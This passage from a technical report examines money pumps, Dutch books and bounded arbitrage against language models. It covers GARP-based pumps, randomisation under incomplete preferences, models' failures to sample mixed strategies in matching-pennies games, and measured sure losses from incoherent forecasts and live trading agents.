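| Ordered and noisy | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Circular and exact | 1 | Just under 1.69 |
| Circular and noisy | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Noise makes the agent with ordered preferences lose money, but it halves the losses of the agent with circular preferences because that agent now refuses some trades it would otherwise always accept.

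More noise can increase an agent's loss, because the trader can respond by charging more. At the trader's best fee, the circular agent loses least when its temperature is half of g, and that loss is also half of g. Above that temperature the loss rises, and above about 2.7 times g the noisy circular agent loses more than the exact one. The same calculation applies to a model with a position bias worth g, so lowering its temperature below half of g increases what a trader can extract.

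The trader needs to know more to exploit a circular agent than an ordered, noisy one, which loses money whichever direction the items are offered in. Offering the items in the wrong direction earns nothing from an exact circular agent, and the noisy circular agent would accept a fee of 1 only 6% of the time.

Foresight protects an agent with circular preferences from some sequences of offers, but it doesn't help a noisy agent with ordered preferences. The noisy agent already ranks refusing above every trade, and it pays only because its choices don't always follow its ranking.

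### Money pumps in choices that satisfy GARP

The first section described an agent that satisfied GARP but could still lose money to a trader who bought its goods in a different order. Lanier and colleagues explain that a record of purchases is free of such pumps exactly when the agent could have been maximising U(x) − p·x, the utility of the goods minus the money spent on them. Economists call this quasilinear utility, and the absence of pumps cyclical monotonicity.

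One direction of the proof is short. Let the trader buy on each day t the bundle that the agent buys on some other day σ(t), using each bundle once. If the agent maximises quasilinear utility, then on every day

$$U(x^t)-p^t\cdot x^t\ \ge\ U(x^{\sigma(t)})-p^t\cdot x^{\sigma(t)}$$

Adding these inequalities over all days cancels the utilities, because each bundle appears once on both sides. This leaves

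$$\sum_t p^t\cdot\left(x^t-x^{\sigma(t)}\right)\le 0$$

The left side is the trader's profit, so the trader can't earn anything.

GARP allows any well-behaved utility function, including ones for which money is worth more on some days than on others. Suppose an agent with a daily budget of 100 buys (34, 33) on the first day at prices (1, 2) and (50, 0) on the second day at prices (2, 1). The first bundle would have cost 101 on the second day, so the purchases satisfy GARP and the efficiency score is 1. But a trader can buy (50, 0) for 50 on the first day and (34, 33) for 101 on the second, then sell the agent both bundles for 200. The profit of 49 is almost a quarter of what the agent spent.

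The agent could have saved that money only by spending 50 on the first day and 101 on the second. Someone with a fixed daily budget can't do this, so this kind of pump is weaker evidence of irrationality than a GARP violation.

The money pump index excludes such cases. As Kader (2026) explains in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, it averages the trader's profit over only the cycles that violate GARP. In the paper's example, a consumer spends 35 over three purchases, and three cycles yield 25%, 12.5% and 20% of the spending involved, for an average of 19.2%. A trader can't run all three cycles at once, because they use the same purchases. The best plan uses all three purchases in one cycle and earns 7, or 20% of the total. Lanier and colleagues call the profit from the best plan the total money pump.

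Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump per purchase settles at a fixed value as the number of purchases grows. A trader can earn that value knowing only how often each price and each bundle occurs. This is an advantage when answers are sampled, because the trader doesn't need to predict each one.

The model from the first section spends 100 on every purchase. At prices (1, 2), it buys (20, 40) in 40% of draws and (60, 20) in the rest, and at prices (2, 1) it buys the mirror images. A trader who can use only one pair of purchases at a time earns 40 in 16% of pairs, an average of 3.2 per purchase. A trader who can store goods earns an average of 8 per purchase. At prices (1, 2), this trader buys (40, 20) for 80 in 40% of cases and (60, 20) for 100 in the rest, and at prices (2, 1) buys the mirror images, for an average cost of 92. Averaging the model's allocations before scoring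 them gives an efficiency score of 1, which does not reflect this loss.

The efficiency score can also greatly overstate the money lost to rare errors. One agent in the previous section split its budget equally 98% of the time, spent it all on the first good 1% of the time, and spent it all on the second good 1% of the time. With enough pooled answers, its efficiency score falls to 0.5, but its long-run pump is only 0.5% of its spending. Lanier and colleagues show that the total pump, as a share of spending, is a version of Afriat's efficiency index that treats the whole record as one large purchase. This version adds up waste across all the purchases, whereas the usual score depends on the worst one.

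An agent can lose money this way without being random. Lanier and colleagues consider one that always responds to the prices from k periods ago. If a fraction α of any deviation from the average price carries over to the next period, the agent loses a share 1 − α^k of what it could have saved by responding to current prices instead of ignoring prices altogether. With a delay of one period, that share is 10% if α is 0.9 and 100% if α is 0.

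The trader never charges a fee in these examples, and the agent always pays the market price. Refusing dominated trades therefore doesn't help.

### Bounded arbitrage

A different kind of trader bets on the agent's choices. Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's betting prices rule out a sure loss exactly when they are the expected payouts under some set of probabilities. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (Nascimento, 2023) extends this to agents who can lose a little. The prices differ from such expected payouts by at most ε in total if and only if no set of bets with stakes of at most 1 guarantees the trader more than ε.

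Nascimento applies the result to choice probabilities. The agent from the fourth section fails the McFadden–Richter axiom because it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each. Suppose it also trades tickets at prices equal to these probabilities, where the ticket "A over B" pays 1 if a ranking yet to be revealed puts A above B. A trader can sell the agent the three tickets for 2.10 and will pay out at most 2. The trader can also buy the three opposite tickets from the agent for 0.90 and will collect at least 1. Together, these trades guarantee a profit of at least 0.20.

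By Nascimento's theorem, the largest profit a trader can guarantee in this way equals the agent's distance from the nearest mixture of orderings. We measure this distance by summing the absolute differences in choice probability over every option on every menu. Here the nearest mixture makes each of the three choices two-thirds of the time. The six differences are each 1/30, so the distance is 0.20. For an agent that follows the cycle every time, the distance is 2.

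The nearest mixture isn't always obvious. Nascimento takes an example with four options from McFadden and Richter, in which an agent chooses evenly from menus of two and four but picks the lowest-numbered option 40% of the time from menus of three. This agent is 0.53 away from one that always chooses evenly, but only 0.10 away from another mixture. Nascimento shows how to find the shortest distance with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

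An agent can lose money to fees even when its distance is small. The logit chooser is exactly a mixture of orderings, so its distance is zero and nobody can guarantee a profit by betting on its choices. But it loses 0.28T per offer, on average, to a trader who charges the most profitable fee, because some orderings in the mixture rank "A and less money" above "A".

Allowing only orderings that rank more money above less would reveal part of the problem. An agent that pays to keep A 22% of the time would then be at least 0.44 away from any permitted mixture. But an agent that pays to swap A for B 22% of the time, and B for A equally often, could still be at distance zero, because a mixture can include some orderings that rank A above B even after the payment and others that rank B above A even after the payment.

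## When choosing at random protects an agent and when it costs

In the previous section, the agent lost money when random errors led it away from its ranking. An agent can also randomise on purpose. Tossing a coin because it can't compare two options can lose it money to a trader, but tossing one to keep an opponent from predicting its choice can prevent losses to that opponent.

### Tossing a coin between options the agent can't compare

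An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it can't compare them. If it is indifferent, it considers the options equally good, and adding a dollar to one would make it prefer that one. If it can't compare them, it may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Someone torn between a career in accounting and one in music would probably still be torn if the accounting job paid a dollar more.

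*Randomization vs. selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that choosing at random costs nothing in the first case but can lose money in the second. Suppose A+ is A with 10 dollars added, and the agent can't compare B with either. The agent holds A+ and tosses a coin whenever it can't compare two options. A trader offers B for A+ and, if the agent accepts, offers A for B. The agent ends up with A+ half the time, B a quarter of the time and A a quarter of the time. When it ends up with A, it has lost 10 dollars.

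A patient trader can make the loss certain by repeating each offer until the agent accepts. Each exchange takes two offers on average, so the trader needs about four offers to take the 10 dollars. An agent that is indifferent between A+ and B is safe from this, because if B is as good as A+, it is better than A, and the agent will refuse to exchange B for A.

Danan's remedy is to select one of the options deliberately, but the selections have to be consistent with a single ranking. An agent that decides to rank B between A+ and A will keep A+. But one that deliberately takes B over A+, and then A over B, will end up with A every time, which is worse than tossing coins.

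The agent can still use randomness. It could toss a coin once at the start to decide whether B ranks above A+ or below A, and follow that ranking from then on. It would end up with A+ or B, each half the time, and never with A. The loss comes from tossing the coin again for every choice, which makes the agent's choices look like those of a mixture of orderings.

### Remembering what the agent turned down

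In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different remedy. The agent can keep choosing at random as long as it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it would refuse to swap B for A.

In the forum debate on incomplete preferences, Thornley proposed a more general version, the Caprice Rule, which represents the agent's preferences with several utility functions. In the example, one function ranks A+ above A above B, and another ranks B above A+ above A. One result is worse than another if no function ranks it higher and at least one ranks it lower. The agent considers every available sequence of trades, discards those that lead to a worse result than some other sequence, and picks freely among the rest. A is worse than A+ on both functions, so the agent can end up with A+ or B but not A.

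The rule requires foresight as well as memory. Suppose the agent starts with A. The trader offers to swap it for B and, if the agent accepts, then offers to swap B for A+. The table shows how often each policy leaves the agent with A when it could have had A+.

| Policy | Starts with A+, offered B, then A | Starts with A, offered B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | 25% | 50% |
| Trade only for something better | 0% | 100% |
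| Toss a coin, but remember what it turned down | 0% | 50% |
| Caprice Rule, with both offers known in advance | 0% | 0% |

Memory is enough to protect the agent in the first sequence, as long as the agent keeps a record of A+ after the trader withdraws it. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no such record, so a trader could get around this protection by making the first offer in one conversation and the second in the next.

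In the second sequence, the agent has to know that A+ is coming. Critics objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is an even chance that the trader will offer A+ after B, the agent compares A with the lottery it would get by accepting B.

But this may not settle the choice. Say the agent plans to take A+ if it gets the chance. It will then finish with either A+, which is better than A, or B, which it can't compare with A. One critic argued that accepting B must therefore be the better choice. Thornley replied that this principle leads to circular preferences. Consider four gambles on one coin toss, where a plus or minus sign marks a slightly better or worse version of A or B:

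| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 on heads, and the agent can't compare them on tails, so the principle ranks 1 above 2. In the same way, it ranks 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1.

An agent that doesn't foresee an offer can still miss A+. So can an agent with a complete ranking, which would refuse B if it ranked B below A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off.

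Gustafsson objects that even an agent that remembers its earlier choices has no reason to rule out A when it holds B and the trader offers A. By then A+ is no longer available, and neither A nor B is better than the other. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he defends the principle behind this objection, Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach.

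This objection is about whether the agent has a reason to follow the rule. A trader can't profit from the lack of a reason if the agent follows the rule anyway. Following it never requires the agent to act against a preference, because the rule uses the agent's past only to settle choices that its preferences leave open. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, has to refuse something it prefers to stop the cycle.

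Another objection is that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down A+ for B, it acts as if it preferred B to A. Thornley agrees that this could happen for every pair of options, but only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time.

### People who choose to randomise

People sometimes randomise deliberately. In *Stochastic choice and preferences* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva distinguish three reasons someone might give different answers to the same question: their preferences change, they make mistakes, or they want to vary their answers, perhaps to hedge or limit regret. As Foster notes, 29% of their subjects paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries.

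Expected utility theory can't explain why anyone would pay for a coin toss between two lotteries, because under the theory, the toss is worth the average of the two, which can't exceed the value of the better one. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews further evidence that people randomise on purpose. Other researchers argue that noise in people's mental calculations can explain both their inconsistent answers and their decisions to randomise.

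People can randomise over a wide range of amounts. In one experiment, subjects compared sure amounts of money with a lottery that paid 20 dollars or nothing with equal chances. They typically randomised for every amount between 5.30 and 12 dollars. Someone who tossed a coin between 11 dollars and the lottery and, if they got the lottery, tossed again between it and 6 dollars would end up with 6 dollars instead of 11 a quarter of the time. This is Danan's example with money in place of A+ and A.

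### Opponents who profit from prediction

Randomising can also protect an agent. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a dollar if the sides match, and the other wins a dollar if they differ. If the agent shows heads with probability p and the opponent knows p, the agent's average loss per round is

$$|2p-1|$$

A completely predictable agent loses a dollar every round, while one that randomly shows each side half the time loses nothing on average, whatever the opponent does.

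Suppose the agent is a language model that gives "heads" a token score 1 higher than "tails". The table compares how much the agent loses per round with how much it loses per offer to the fee-charging trader from the previous section. One unit of score counts as one dollar.

| Temperature | Loss to an opponent who predicts | Loss to a trader who charges the best fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | 0.03 |
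| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Raising the temperature reduces the agent's losses to an opponent who predicts its choices, but increases its losses to the fee-charging trader. In matching pennies, neither side of the coin is better until the opponent has chosen, so the agent gives up nothing by choosing at random. With the trader, each random acceptance is a mistake, and the trader profits without predicting which offers the agent will accept.

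An even mix isn't always the right one. Foster used an asymmetric version of matching pennies from a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. With a base prize of 10 dollars and a top prize eight times as large, the payoffs to Row and Column are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, each player's mix gives the other the same expected payoff from either action. If Row plays Top with probability q, Column earns 10q + 20(1 − q) from Left and 20q + 10(1 − q) from Right, which are equal when q is one half. If Column plays Left with probability r, Row earns 80r + 10(1 − r) from Top and 10r + 20(1 − r) from Bottom, which are equal when r is one eighth. Row's large prize therefore changes Column's equilibrium mix but not Row's.

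If Row always plays Top in the hope of winning 80 dollars, Column can always play Right. Row then earns 10 dollars a round instead of the equilibrium average of 18.75, and Column earns 20 instead of 15.

### How well language models randomise

When Foster's six models reasoned before answering, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when the prize was largest. People made the same mistake in Goeree and Holt's experiment, where 96% played Top. The models often worked out the equilibrium. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the correct mix before giving a reason to choose one action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports a similar gap between working out a mixed strategy and carrying it out. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded like a step function, switching abruptly from one action to the other.

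To test the second skill alone, Foster told the models what probability to give each action. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always chose the more likely action. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely action in only 6 of 960 replies, when about 166 would have been correct.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the same problem in GPT-4o, an older model. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. It gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

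They traced part of the problem to assistant training. They measured error by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed probabilities. For OLMo 2, whose developers published every stage of training, the average error rose from 0.24 before assistant training to 0.44 after its last stage.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how much such predictability hurts a model's results in games. Versions of Llama 3.1 played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors at a temperature of 1. Their opponent saw the model's probabilities before each round and played the move that would beat its most likely one. A perfect randomiser would win as often as it lost. Per 100 rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's assistant version lost 50 more than it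 won.

An agent that chooses each action equally often can still be exploited in repeated play. When Foster asked for an even mix and showed the models their own earlier choices, five of the six chose the named action between 49% and 55% of the time, but they switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent in matching pennies who always bet on a switch would win between 0.60 and 0.98 dollars per round. Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, so anyone who had seen nine choices could predict the tenth. Independent draws would produce an exact split in about 12 of the 48.

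### Why temperature is a poor substitute for a mixed strategy

Temperature adds randomness, but it doesn't let a model choose the mix. Suppose Column should play Right with odds of 7 to 1, and the model answers with a single token. If Right's score is higher by Δ, the temperature that gives those odds is

$$T=\frac{\Delta}{\ln 7}$$

For a gap of 4, this temperature is about 2.06. If listing the actions in a different order reduced the gap to 2, the model would play Left 27% of the time at the same temperature, instead of 12.5%. If the model gave Left the higher score, no temperature would make Right the more likely answer.

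The required temperature can also exceed the maximum a provider allows. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's top two scores differed by more than 14, and a 70–30 split at that gap needs a temperature of nearly 17. OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2, and at that temperature the model would give the less likely answer about once in 1,100 calls.

Foster varied the temperature for the open-weight models when they answered without reasoning. As the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1, Qwen3.8's average error in matching the requested probabilities fell from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely action at any temperature up to 1.5. In the game with the largest prize, the share of the time it played Left as Column rose from 28% to 32%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%. 13% of its replies in the game were invalid at a temperature of 2.

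When a model reasons before it answers, temperature mostly varies the reasoning, and differently worded replies can still reach the same answer. Foster sampled Gemma 4 at a temperature of 1, yet on 65 of the 72 Row prompts with the two larger prizes, it played Top in all 40 replies.

### Giving the model an outside source of randomness

People who randomise well may also rely on outside help. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) describes a player in a horse-racing game who, after several rounds, began using prime numbers to randomise, which evened out the results.

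Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. When he also told them the probabilities to use, all six used the tool in nearly every decision. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to at most 3, about what sampling error alone would produce.

In the game, the models had to decide whether to use the tool and what mix to aim for. To estimate how much an opponent could gain, Foster used half of each prompt's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure that action's payoff. The gains are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. The second column covers only the two larger prizes.

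| Model | Decisions using the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the payoffs gave Gemma 4 no reason to favour either action, it used the tool in 98% of decisions and played close to an even mix, which left an opponent almost nothing to exploit. When Row's prize was larger, it rarely used the tool and went back to choosing the action that looked better, which made it predictable.

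Nemotron often used the tool, but with the wrong probabilities. When the prize was largest, it played Left as Column 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. In the example above, a Row player who always chose Top against that mix would earn about 31 dollars a round instead of 18.75.

Foster recommends giving the model both the tool and the probabilities when the right mix is known. Otherwise, an opponent who learns a model's habits from one user's agent may be able to use them against every other agent running on the same model.

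## Measured losses of language models to betting and trading counterparties

Most measurements of how much a counterparty could win from a language model are based on the model's stated probabilities. An experimenter asks for the probabilities of related events and calculates the largest profit that someone betting at those odds could guarantee. Usually nobody places the bets, and the model gives each answer in a separate conversation, but an agent in a live market can see its past trades and react to them. In both settings, the loss could come from random variation in the model's output or from a contradiction that recurs every time.

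### Forecasts of stock returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, for 100 combinations of stock and date in late 2025. Each prompt showed the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company. The next return could fall into one of four bins, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These bins combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

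An arbitrageur can bet for or against any event at the stated probability. Write p for the probabilities and b for the stakes, with a negative stake for a bet against an event. M is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in bin j, and 0 otherwise. The largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake is

$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The inner minimum is the arbitrageur's profit in the worst bin, and a linear program finds the stakes that maximize it. The maximum profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. Otherwise it equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance is the largest difference on any single event.

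In one particularly incoherent example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they total 0.7833. The arbitrageur bets a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one. The payoffs cancel in every bin, leaving a profit of a third of the gap, or 0.011. All three answers are whole numbers of sixtieths (24, 23 and 49), so the model probably counted the 60 returns in the prompt and was off by two.

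For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the mean profit was 0.0021, or 21 cents per 100 dollars staked. The profit was at least 1% in six of the 100 cases. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005. For Mistral Small 3.2, at the other extreme, the mean profit was 0.199, or about 20 dollars per 100 staked. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the mean squared error of probability forecasts) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

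GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had picked it for closer study because early tests on other data suggested it was unusually coherent. If it mostly counts past returns, that could explain its coherence, since correct counts always give coherent probabilities.

### Random slips or stable contradictions

Andrews and Sarkar put every question to GPT-OSS-120B five times at a temperature of 1, calculated the profit separately for each pass and averaged the results. For 95% of the questions, all five answers were the same. Averaging the answers before calculating the profit lowered the profit only modestly. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness is not the main cause of the model's incoherence.

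This evidence seems weaker than it looks. Suppose a model is coherent except that it miscounts by one day in one pass out of five, which makes one probability too high by 1/60. The probabilities of that event and its opposite then add up to 1 + 1/60, so an arbitrageur can earn 1/120 in that pass, or 1/600 on average over the five. If we average the answers first, the probability is too high by 1/300 and the arbitrageur can still earn 1/600, because averaging removes errors that offset each other but not rare, isolated ones.

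Rare slips could account for much of the measured loss. Answers varied on about 70 of the 1,400 questions. One slip on each of those would produce a mean profit of about 0.0012, more than half of the 0.0021 that Andrews and Sarkar found. Scoring the most common of the five answers to each question would be a better test, because it would remove isolated slips but keep stable contradictions.

The other 14 models answered each question only once, so there are no repeats to compare. Eight of them, the Claude and GPT-5.6 models, didn't accept a temperature setting. The size of the profit still gives some indication of the cause, because random errors around a coherent forecast can't produce a profit larger than the biggest error among the 14 answers. For noise alone to explain Mistral Small's result, its biggest error would have to average at least 20 percentage points. That is possible, but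 a stable contradiction seems more likely.

### Related events and irrelevant notes

Adding events can only raise the guaranteed profit, just as adding budgets can only lower an efficiency score. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks. Adding 16 joint events, such as both returns falling in the lowest bin, raised the mean profit by 0.0024.

Another comparison tested whether the relationships between events mattered as well as their number. It used sets of eight events, each containing the four bins for one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events together made up one of the bins, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's probability. In the other sets, the joint events were spread across different bins. The profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked sets, and a similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021.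 Random errors could also produce this increase, because each additional equation is another that an error can violate.

The experiments with irrelevant remarks are better evidence of stable inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar added a short remark from the user to every question, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. At least six of the seven remarks raised the profit significantly, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from the remark that the user felt optimistic about the stock and the remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

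If the note moved every answer 5% of the way to 70%, the probabilities of the four bins would add up to 1.09. A counterparty who bet a quarter of a unit against each bin would then make a guaranteed profit of 0.0225, about 11 times the original figure. Neither averaging nor voting would remove this loss, because the note shifts every draw in the same direction.

Giving the model useful information didn't reliably reduce the profit made against it. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit a lot. Telling the model how many past returns fell in each bin lowered the profit, but telling it to count them itself and then apply its judgement raised the profit. Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single query reduced the profit to almost nothing.

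### Separate chats and single conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with forecasts about politics, business and war. They tested three models on ten scenarios for each of three rules:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: an event should be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes.
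- Normalization: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%.

The table shows answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats. The last column is the model's guaranteed loss if a trader uses the model's probabilities as prices to buy and sell tickets that pay one dollar each.

| Rule | First question | Second question | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone else wins: 55% | 5 cents |
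| Normalization | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a given date: 35% | It does not: 88% | 23 cents |
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% | At least 20 cents |
| Extensionality | At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | 7 cents |

When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. When they were asked in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B had a violation in one of 30 scenarios.

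Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so a little noise could produce a high violation rate. Suppose a model answers 50% in six draws out of ten, 45% in two and 55% in two. Two draws will then differ 56% of the time, so the model would fail more than half of the extensionality tests even if it had no stable contradictions. The same is true of normalization tests when both sides of a question get answers like these. The 23-cent gap in the table is too big to come from noise of this size, but only repeated draws could show whether it recurs.

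Some of the paired questions were not exactly equivalent. In one pair, the first question was whether federal courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting, and the second was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen 2.5 32B's answers of 70% to the first question and 60% to the second were not necessarily inconsistent.

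The improvement within a single conversation doesn't show what caused the violations, because a model that sees its first answer can calculate the second from it. This removes discrepancies whether they came from noise or wording. The improvement also offers little protection against a counterparty who can open a new conversation for each bet.

### Prices that depend on the format of the question

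Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, read the probability of a "yes" answer directly from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and used it as the model's price for a claim. Prices within one question format were close to coherent. But a trader who combined bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in different formats, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy didn't sample answers, so the models' losses must come from stable contradictions rather than sampling noise.

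He also proves that ordinary training can produce contradictions between formats. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. Each author writes in their own style 60% of the time and in the other's style 40% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% in the asserting author's style and 40% in the denying author's style. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 60 cents in the first style, then buy it back for 40 cents in the second. The trader keeps 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More training text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

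Dragonevskiy then trained models against a trader that looked for such bets. This cut losses on negations about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented this. At 7 billion parameters, however, near-zero losses came with near-total confidence on most questions. A model that assigns a probability of 100% to a false claim and 0% to its negation avoids guaranteed losses, but it will lose heavily when bets are settled according to the facts.

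### A sure loss from changing forecasts

A trader can also bet both before and after the model learns something. A coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to state after the news. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, write D for the total variation distance between the current forecast and that average. They prove that the largest sure loss, as a share of the agent's wealth, is

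$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

Suppose an agent with 110 dollars says that the chance of rain on Sunday is 60%. Tomorrow it will read a weather report, which it considers equally likely to be good or bad, and it will then say either 20% or 80%. The average is 50%, so D is 0.1. The trader makes three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair:

1. Today, the trader sells the agent a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains, for 60 dollars.
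2. Today, the trader pays the agent 50 dollars for a promise to hand over whatever that ticket is worth tomorrow, which will be 20 or 80 dollars.
3. Tomorrow, the trader buys an identical ticket from the agent at tomorrow's price.

The money from the third trade covers the agent's promise, and the two tickets cancel. The agent ends up with 100 dollars whatever the weather. It has lost 10 of its 110 dollars, or 9.1% (0.1/1.1).

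The trader can't use a larger ticket, because the agent must have enough money to cover the most it could owe. After the third trade, the agent has 100 dollars and could owe 100 on the ticket it has just sold; the rule doesn't count the matching ticket the agent holds. No other set of trades can guarantee a larger loss. If the agent is certain to lose a share L of its wealth, then under this rule its payoff from today's bets on the rain can vary by at most 1 − L. Since the agent considers every trade fair, its sure loss is at most D times that variation. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to the formula.

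This is a theorem, so it doesn't show how large D is for any language model. It applies whether D comes from noise or from a stable contradiction. If a model's forecasts average 50% but today's answer is 60%, a trader who sees that answer before choosing a side can make the same three trades. A model's individual answers can therefore expose it to a sure loss even when its average forecasts are coherent.

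The 9.1% isn't directly comparable with the profits that Andrews and Sarkar report. If a model gave an event a probability of 60% in one session and 50% in another, their measure would be 0.05, because it divides the profit by the total stake instead of the agent's wealth.

### From recorded cycles to money pumps

Money pumps exploit choices rather than stated probabilities. Andrews cites Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper's *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025) for the observation that incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences both make language models directly exploitable.

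A cycle in a model's recorded choices is a reliable money pump only if the model repeats those choices. An agent with stable circular preferences would repeat the cycle every time, but the logit chooser from the fourth section would repeat it only 6.4% of the time at a temperature of 1, even if the trader charged no fee. Stable circular preferences may be uncommon, since the Llama models that Song and colleagues tested generally satisfied transitivity.

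### Money lost in live trading

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with real money and that Qwen3-235B agents managed for 21 days. The agents traded the cryptocurrency ether in a market of 12 memecoins, and each account called the model about 100 times a day. A second group of agents, which ran from June to August 2026, traded perpetual futures, mostly through simulated accounts of 10,000 dollars at live prices. This group lost money and did worse than its benchmark of retail traders.

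These losses don't measure how consistent the agents were. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and a trader without that ability tends to lose the amount it pays in trading costs, even if its choices are perfectly consistent. The users also wrote different strategies for their agents, so differences between accounts don't measure noise in the model.

A laboratory market makes mistakes easier to identify because the experimenter knows what the asset is worth. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), agents trade an asset that pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, in each of 30 periods, and then pays 14 at the end. Cash earns 5% interest per period. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so the asset is worth 14 throughout. An agent that buys at 16 has overpaid by 2, although it might be able to resell at a higher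 price.

The agents submit orders and price forecasts in every round, and earlier rounds can influence their decisions, so one random overpayment in the third round could change every later price. Two runs of the same model could end with very different losses, and the totals wouldn't show how much of the difference came from sampling. An experimenter could measure the sampling noise by saving the history up to a given round, generating the model's next order from it many times, and calculating the spread of those orders. Repeated offers to buy well above 14 would suggest a stable error, unless the model also forecast a higher price at which it could resell.

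None of these experiments links a model's efficiency score to its losses in live trading, and possibly no study does. Testing the same models on budget tasks and in a market of this kind, at several temperatures, would show whether higher scores go with smaller losses.
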